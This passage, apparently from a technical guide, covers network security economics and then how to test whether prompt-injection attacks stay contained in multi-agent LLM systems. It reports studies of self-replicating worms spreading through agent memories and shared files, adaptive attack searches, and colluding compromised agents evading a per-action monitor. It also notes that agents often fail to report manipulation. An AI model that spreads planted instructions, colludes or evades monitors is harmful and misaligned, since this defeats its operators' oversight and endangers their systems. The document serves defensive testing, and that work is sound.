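Here Qⱼᵢ is the probability that the attack can reach owner j only through owner i, assuming i doesn't resist. This extra term is never negative, so an owner who ignores it never buys more protection than is best for the whole network, given the other owners' choices.

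Some owners may spend more on protection than they would under the best overall plan, because a neighbour that spends too little exposes them to more risk. But Acemoglu and colleagues prove that owners in a symmetric network, such as a ring, all underspend when they all choose the same amount. The same is true in any connected network if the cost of protection rises so steeply that everyone buys only a little.

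In that second case, the gap is widest at the owner who is most often a *gatekeeper*, meaning a node that every route between two others has to pass through. In the five-node star, the hub is a gatekeeper between every pair of leaves. Suppose an attack is certain to start somewhere, each compromised owner loses 100, and a probability s of resisting costs 1,000s². The equations then give these results, where the expected cost includes both protection and losses:

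| Owner | Resistance, own choice | Resistance, best for all | Expected cost, own choice | Expected cost, best for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 4.8% | 18.8% | 94 | 112 |
| Each leaf | 4.7% | 7.1% | 91 | 81 |

When the hub's owner decides alone, they buy about as much protection as a leaf's owner. Under the best plan, they buy almost four times as much, and their expected cost rises by 18. The leaves' owners save about 42 in total, so they could compensate the hub's owner and still be better off.

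### Attackers who choose their target

These results assume that targets are chosen at random. If the attacker can see which owners have protection, an owner who buys it may just divert the attack to another owner.

Suppose two owners have no link between them, and an attacker will attack the weaker one, or choose at random if they are equally weak. An attack on an unprotected owner succeeds half the time and causes a loss of 100. Protection costs 10 and lowers the success rate to 40%. If neither owner buys protection, each expects to lose 25. If only one does, that owner pays 10 and the attacker goes to the other, who now expects to lose 50. The other owner therefore buys protection too, and each ends up with an expected cost of 30, which is 5 more than if neither had bought it.

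In a network, one owner's protection can help its neighbours by stopping an attack from spreading. It can also make them likelier targets, so an owner wants more protection when others buy more. Acemoglu and colleagues find that when the attacker chooses where to start, owners can spend too much or too little on protection, even in a symmetric network.

Hidden protection doesn't divert attacks in this way. Kunreuther and Heal cite work by Ayres and Levitt on LoJack, a device for tracing stolen cars that thieves can't detect. Since any car might have one, each device also helps protect the cars without one, so owners buy too few.

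*Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, 2012) extends Kunreuther and Heal's game with an attacker that can directly attack at most one owner. If the attacker were certain to attack a particular owner, that owner would protect itself and the attacker would go elsewhere, leaving the owner with no reason to keep paying. Chan and colleagues prove that no fixed set of choices is stable if protection is worth buying against an attack that is sure to come and an unprotected owner is worth attacking. At least some choices in a stable outcome must therefore be random.

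In the five-node star, an attack on an unprotected node has a 50% chance of causing a loss of 100 there and a 10% chance of causing that loss at each neighbour instead. Protection costs 5 and doesn't stop failures that arrive from neighbours. The attacker gains whatever the owners lose but pays 18 to attack. The expected damage from an attack is 90 if it targets an unprotected hub and 60 if it targets an unprotected leaf. In the stable outcome, the hub protects with a probability of 80% and each leaf with a probability of 70%, which lowers the expected damage from attacking the hub or any leaf to 18.

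The hub's owner doesn't care about the leaves, but the hub is a more attractive target because harm can spread from it to them. A deliberate attacker can therefore give owners a reason to protect the nodes that matter most to others. The percentages may make more sense as the attacker's estimate of how likely each owner is to have protection than as literal probabilities, since companies don't decide at random whether to buy a firewall.

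Chan and colleagues also simulated their game on a real map of 27,106 networks that make up the internet, with invented costs and losses. In this simulation, protection also blocked most failures that spread from neighbours. In the version with fixed values, nobody bought protection in any stable outcome the simulation found. Protection cost a thousandth of the possible loss, but there was only one attack and so many possible targets that each owner's risk was probably too low to justify buying it.

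### How links change who pays

Well-connected owners have more reason to spend on protection if it also blocks failures from neighbours, but less reason if it covers only direct risk. Suppose every neighbour is unprotected and has a 10% chance of passing on a failure, with the other numbers as in the two-owner example. Protection against direct risk alone is worth 18 to an owner with one link but only about 7 to an owner with ten, who will probably suffer the loss through a neighbour anyway. Protection that also blocks neighbours' failures is worth 28 to the owner with one link and about 72 to the owner with ten.

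Leduc and Momot (2017), in *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems*, find the same pattern when owners know how many links they have but not the rest of the network. Owners with many links buy vaccines and antivirus software, which also stop infections from neighbours, and owners with few links rely on the well-connected owners' protection. Airport security, which Leduc and Momot group with two-factor login, doesn't stop threats that arrive through neighbours, so the owners with few links invest in it and the hubs stay exposed. A defender therefore needs to know what a product protects against to predict which owners will underspend.

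More links can also make a large outbreak more likely, even when more owners protect themselves. *Interdependent Security with Strategic Agents and Cascades of Infection* (La, 2015) models owners who can each buy protection, buy insurance or do nothing. Only owners with at least a certain number of links buy protection. In many of La's calculations, as the average number of links rose, a larger share of owners bought protection, but the minimum number of links at which they bought it also rose, as did the chance that one infection would reach a large part of the network.

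La suspects that free-riding explains this. Once the best-connected owners protect themselves, some owners with slightly fewer links feel safe enough to stop paying for protection, and an infection can then spread through their many links. The analysis assumes that an owner's neighbours are rarely linked to one another, which is often false in social networks.

An owner may not notice the growing risk of a large outbreak. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (La, 2017) finds that an owner whose own links stay the same suffers fewer attacks as the rest of the network becomes more connected, because better-connected neighbours invest more in protection. That model differs from the one for large outbreaks, so the two results may not hold in the same network. But they suggest that an owner's incident records could be a poor guide to the risk of a large outbreak.

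The pattern of links matters as well as their number. According to *Effects of Degree Correlations in Interdependent Security* (La, 2017), when highly connected systems link mainly to each other, the average risk from neighbours falls if the available protection works well and rises if it works badly.

### Remedies and when they work

Kunreuther and Heal compare several ways to get owners to protect themselves. The table applies them to the two-owner example, where protection costs 19.

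| Remedy | Effect | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | Both owners pay 19 instead of expecting to lose 28 | Somebody enforces it |
| Liability for harm to neighbours | Protection is worth buying at any price below 30 | The victim can prove where the failure began |
| A separate insurer for each owner | Protection lowers the premium by only 18 if the neighbour is unprotected | The neighbour already protects |
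| One insurer for both owners | The insurer requires both to protect and lowers each premium by 20 | The insurer can check that they did |
| Fine or subsidy | Any amount above 1 makes an owner protect | The regulator knows the costs and risks |

An industry association can set a minimum standard without government action. For instance, airlines could refuse bags from any airline that doesn't screen them. This works only if the owners who don't comply need the members' business. A single standard also suits the star network poorly, because the hub should buy more than twice as much protection as a leaf.

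Liability depends on tracing the failure. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988, experts needed months to work out which bag had held it and where the bag had come from. Tracing a failure through a computer network may be just as slow.

Insurance also has problems, which La reviews. An insured owner may become careless, and one attack can cause so many claims at once that insurers can't cover them. Hofmann's work suggests that a single insurer can do better than competing insurers because it bears the losses on both sides of a link. A company that manages security for many owners has the same advantage, but Zhao and colleagues found that owners want to hire such a company only when there are few owners.

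Subsidizing only some owners may be enough. In the two-owner example, paying one owner just over 1 persuades it to protect, and the other then protects without a subsidy. But if protection costs between 20 and 28, paying one owner doesn't persuade the other. *Interdependent Security*, another paper by Heal and Kunreuther, describes the smallest group whose protection tips everyone else into protecting, and shows that it is also the cheapest group to persuade.

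Subsidising hubs makes most sense when the product covers only direct risk, because hubs are then the least likely to buy it. If the product also blocks failures spreading from neighbours, many hubs would buy it anyway, though perhaps still less of it than the network needs. Acemoglu and colleagues' results suggest basing the subsidy on how often an owner is a gatekeeper that attacks must pass through to reach others. An owner with many links is not a gatekeeper if attacks can easily go around it.

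A regulator could also charge each owner for the risk it creates for others. La proves that, under certain conditions, the right charges lead owners to the choices with the lowest total cost. The regulator would need to know how much each owner's spending changes everyone else's risk, which is hard to measure.

All these remedies raise spending, so they can do harm where owners already spend too much to divert attackers. In the example of the two unlinked owners, a minimum standard would keep each owner's cost at 30. Sharing losses equally would work better, because an owner who protected alone would then pay 10 plus half of the other's expected loss of 50, or 35, compared with 25 if neither protected. Zhao and colleagues also found that pooling risks helps against overspending but doesn't fix underspending.

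### How far anyone has tested these models

These models are supported mainly by proofs and simulations, with little evidence of what owners actually spend. Chan and colleagues used a real map but invented the prices and losses. Acemoglu and colleagues checked their approximations on small artificial networks, which tests the mathematics but not whether owners behave as the equations predict. La expects the general patterns to be informative but doesn't claim that the numbers hold in practice. The LoJack research uses real crime data, but it concerns car theft, which doesn't spread from one victim to the next.

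Kunreuther and Heal assume that owners know the costs and probabilities, including the risk from their neighbours. In the two-owner example, the decision to protect alone depends on a difference of 1 in an expected cost of nearly 30. A small error in estimating p or q could reverse that decision, and real owners may not make such a calculation.

The models were also built for airlines, diseases and ordinary computer networks. A group of hospitals that trains a machine-learning model together would have to estimate its own values of p and q to tell whether its members needed a rule, a subsidy or only a promise.

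## Testing whether an attack stays contained

Testing whether a defence stops an attack from spreading requires the whole network, or a working copy of it that can't reach real customers or accounts.

### Running the test

The tester first writes down which nodes the attacker can reach, what it knows about the defence, how many messages it can send and how long it can keep trying. For the company whose six agents deal with suppliers, the attacker might send 50 emails from an ordinary address and know every agent's role, but have no access to the company's files. A result of "no spread" means little unless these limits are stated.

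Next, the tester chooses where the attack begins. Starting at random nodes shows the average danger, and starting at hubs shows what happens when the attacker compromises a well-connected node. The tester should also search for the worst entry node, using the map to pick candidates and short trial runs to compare them. This node may have few links but write to a file that every agent loads.

The tester then runs each attack with and without the defence, from the same starting state. Without the undefended run, the tester can't tell whether the defence stopped a failed attack or the attack would have failed anyway. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework for such comparisons. It also runs each set-up without an attack, to measure how much the defence disrupts ordinary work.

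In every run, the tester records when each node reads the malicious content, stores it, acts on it and passes it on. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of agent teams that browse the web, labels a trial "inconclusive" if the team never reached the malicious content, and "resisted" only if the team reached it and refused. Without this distinction, teams that happened to visit other pages would look robust.

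Finally, the tester repeats the tests with other topologies and models. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, stronger standing instructions prevented almost all compromises of agents built on Claude 4.5 but left those built on GPT models vulnerable. Hagag and colleagues found that harmful requests succeeded 17% of the time when a Qwen3 agent worked alone and 36% when several worked in a star topology.

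How well a defense works also depends on the kind of attack. In one set of coding tests, a monitor that checked each action cut the success rate of a single compromised agent from 72% to 12%. Two agents working together still succeeded 30% of the time, because each action could look harmless by itself.

### What each measure can hide

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
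| Success at the target | Share of runs in which the target node does what the attacker wants | Nodes that carry the attack but haven't yet passed it to the target |
| Share of nodes compromised | Compromised nodes divided by all nodes | Which nodes fell: one payment agent among 50 agents is only 2% |
| Reproduction number | Average number of further nodes that each compromised node compromises | A few nodes that cause most of the spread |
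| Time to detection | Time from the first compromise to the first alarm | Attacks that never set off an alarm and so have no time to average |
| Task performance | Share of ordinary tasks completed correctly, with and without the defence | Delays, repeated attempts and extra work for staff |
| Healthy nodes wrongly isolated | Healthy nodes isolated divided by all healthy nodes | How long they stay isolated and how many others depend on them |

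The first three measures depend on what counts as compromised. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates people who each have an AI assistant. The assistants can't message each other, but they read and write files that their users share. A malicious instruction in one file can enter an assistant's memory, and the assistant may then copy it into other files. In the main tests, the assistants also sent their files to the attacker's server, which restored the full instruction. When all the assistants used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% stored the attacker's goal, but only 71% also kept the instructions for spreading it.

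*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes tests of AgentWorm, a self-replicating attack on OpenClaw agents. A filter could stop an agent from running the harmful command while the agent still stored the attack and passed it on. A tester who counts only harmful actions would miss the infection, and the agent could do harm later if given wider permissions.

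The reproduction number can mislead if the tester averages it over a whole outbreak. Suppose an attack starts at three of 30 agents and eventually compromises all of them. The other 27 were each infected by another agent, so the average is 27/30 = 0.9, which is below 1 even though the attack reached every agent. The tester should calculate the average early, while most agents are still uncompromised. In simulations with 30 assistants and three starting points, *Share-Borne AI Virus* found that each assistant infected early went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. Over the full runs, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of the transmissions.

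Task performance can look normal even when a defence often blocks legitimate actions. The monitor that Hagag and colleagues tested wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of ordinary coding tasks, but the agents tried again and completed about as many tasks as before. Making the monitor more lenient removed the false alarms but raised the compromised agent's success rate from 12% to 30%.

### How many trials are enough

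Suppose a compromised agent has a probability p of passing the attack on at each contact with a healthy agent. The chance of seeing no transmission in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails to spread in all 60 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its transmission rate is 4.9% per encounter. At that rate, a compromised agent that meets 30 others before anyone cleans it would compromise about 1.5 of them on average (30 × 0.049). That is more than one new compromise per agent, so 60 clean trials don't rule out an attack that keeps spreading.

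To show that the reproduction number is below 1 for an agent with 30 contacts, the tester has to show that p is below 1/30. This requires

(29/30)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(29/30) ≈ 88.4

or 89 trials without a transmission. If the attack spreads once during the test, the tester needs 141 trials in total to support the same claim. For an agent with 100 contacts, even a perfect record has to cover 299 trials.

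A published result of 0% calls for the same caution. In one test by Hagag and colleagues, three defences each blocked all 160 requests for malicious code. The researchers report an upper limit of 2.3% on the attack's success rate, using a slightly more cautious formula. If each contact carried a 2.3% chance of transmission, an agent with 44 contacts could have a reproduction number above 1.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and equally likely to transmit the attack. Suppose the 60 trials consist of six wordings of an attack, each repeated ten times, and each wording either always works or never does. The tester then has only six independent results, which raises the upper limit to 39% and the possible reproduction number to almost 12. Varying the wording, the task and the agents' earlier history is better than repeating one trial many times.

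Trials in which the second agent never read the attack don't count either. If that happened in half of the 60 trials, the limit is 9.5%, and the reproduction number could be as high as 2.9. Multiplying by 30 also treats every contact as if it were like those in the test, so the result may be too low for a supervisor whose messages other agents usually obey.

### Why a test has to run for days

Running many trials doesn't help if each one ends too soon. *Emergence World: Adversarial Stress-Testing of Long-Horizon Multi-Agent Systems* reports an experiment that ran eight simulated worlds, each with ten agents, for 16 days (as summarised by Adrien, 2026, in *Ces agents IA repèrent le piège… puis tombent quand même dedans*). The platform gives every agent more than 120 tools and three kinds of lasting memory (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026, *Emergence World*).

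The researchers hid malicious instructions in content, planted false information and exposed agents' private memories to other agents. According to Adrien, none of the eight worlds properly withstood all three attacks. Some agents recognised the malicious content and warned their neighbours, but kept using it. Some of the instructions ended up in the agents' memories. In one case, agents reopened a stored malicious address about 46 hours after the attack, so a one-day test would have missed it.

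The researchers designed these worlds to expose weaknesses, so the results don't show how often such delays happen in ordinary use. But delays also appeared in the simulations of shared files. In one run of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the spread from one of the original files stopped for 23 time steps, then reached five more assistants. The infected files had stayed in circulation throughout.

Ending a test early also makes an attack look weaker than it is. Suppose an attack reaches a second agent in 20 runs. In 12 of them it goes on to a third agent, in three it dies out, and in five the test ends too early to tell. Dividing 12 by 20 gives a 60% chance of reaching the third agent. The *Kaplan-Meier estimator*, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, counts only the three runs where the attack died out as failures, so its estimate is 1 − 3/20, or 85%. It multiplies the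 estimates for each step to estimate the chance of reaching agents further along the chain.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* uses this correction. It made a large difference for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because in 65 of 69 runs the attack either infected every assistant or the run ended before anyone could tell whether the chain had stopped. But the paper counts a chain as stopped once it has gone more than three time steps without spreading further. That rule would have counted the chain that resumed after 23 steps as stopped, so even the corrected figures may be too low.

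How long a test should run depends on how long the agents can store something before using it again. If an agent reads its notes only when it writes a monthly report, the test should include the end of a month. In a simulation, the tester can move the clock forward instead of waiting.

### Letting the attacker adapt

The trial count covers only the attack the tester tried, and a real attacker will look for a better one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks that broke 12 language-model defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Many defences for graph classifiers also did much worse once researchers designed attacks against them. Hagag and colleagues acknowledge that their own attacks were fixed and probably make the defences look better than they are.

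The tester should search for attacks with the defence switched on, and report how long the search lasted. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an AI agent searched for wording that would spread from one assistant to another in most runs. It took 109 test runs to succeed against GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 against GPT-5.6 Luna. After about 570 runs against Luna, the success rate was around 10%, but it was then near zero for roughly another 1,500 runs before it started to rise. A tester who gave up during those 1,500 runs would have seen little sign of danger.

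Even the long search cost only about $199 in calls to Luna, not counting the cost of the agent that did the searching. The researchers stopped a search against Grok 4.6 after 571 runs, when the success rate was about 20%. They expect a longer search to succeed, but they didn't test this. A failed search is evidence only about attackers with a similar budget.

The tester should choose the strongest attack using one set of tasks and measure its success on another, because the best score among several hundred candidate attacks will be partly due to luck. The tester should run the 89 trials on the second set, using the chosen attack.

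People may find weaknesses that an automated search misses. Shapira (2026) describes a two-week test in which 20 researchers interacted with six agents that had email accounts, persistent files and unrestricted command-line access. Some researchers made ordinary requests, while others impersonated the agents' owners or planted instructions. Together, the researchers found ten security vulnerabilities. A company could invite its own staff to run a similar test on a copy of its network.

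### Recognising a failure and responding to it

The clearest sign that containment has failed is content appearing where it should have no way of reaching, such as a phrase from an outside email in the notes of an agent that reads only order numbers. Other signs include several agents contacting the same new address, an agent trying to change its standing instructions, and an agent misbehaving again after it has been cleaned. Each can have an innocent cause, but two or more at once would justify isolating the agents involved.

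The defender can't rely on the agents to report an attack. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, agents built on Claude 4.5 flagged the manipulation in about 11% of runs, and those built on GPT models never did. Agreement between agents isn't reassuring either. In a live network of agents, Microsoft observed that an attacker could use a trusted agent's reputation to introduce a false claim, which other agents then backed with convincing but fabricated evidence. An attacker could also take over the process the agents used to check each other's claims.

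The defender should first isolate every suspected agent at the same time, along with the files and queues they share, so that the agents can't reinfect one another. Before deleting anything, the defender should copy the logs and memories, which may be the only way to find out where the attack entered.

The next step is to clear the attack from memory. Restarting the agents isn't enough, because the attack survived five restarts in each of the 90 AgentWorm trials that checked for this. Asking an agent to remove the malicious memory is also unreliable. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemSecBench* with 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of cases, but they also kept the useful memories the test required in only 56.1%. The second figure ranged from 21% to 93% across combinations.

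Shared files need cleaning too, starting with the most widely read. In one run from *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single file led to 22 of the 30 infections, 14 of them directly.

The defender can then restore memories and files from a backup, which has to be older than the first compromise. That compromise may have happened well before the first alarm. If agents stored a malicious address on Monday morning and opened it on Wednesday, Tuesday night's backup would contain it. Restoring an older backup loses more legitimate work, so someone may have to review the recent notes and put the useful ones back by hand. The defender should also replace any credentials the agents could use, and check that the old ones no longer work. Cline deleted the wrong credential and missed that check.

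Before reconnecting the agents, the defender should retest the restored network with the original attack and new versions of it. If the attack lay dormant for two days, the retest should last longer than that. It is safest to reconnect a few agents at a time, starting with those that have the fewest permissions and ending with the payment agent.
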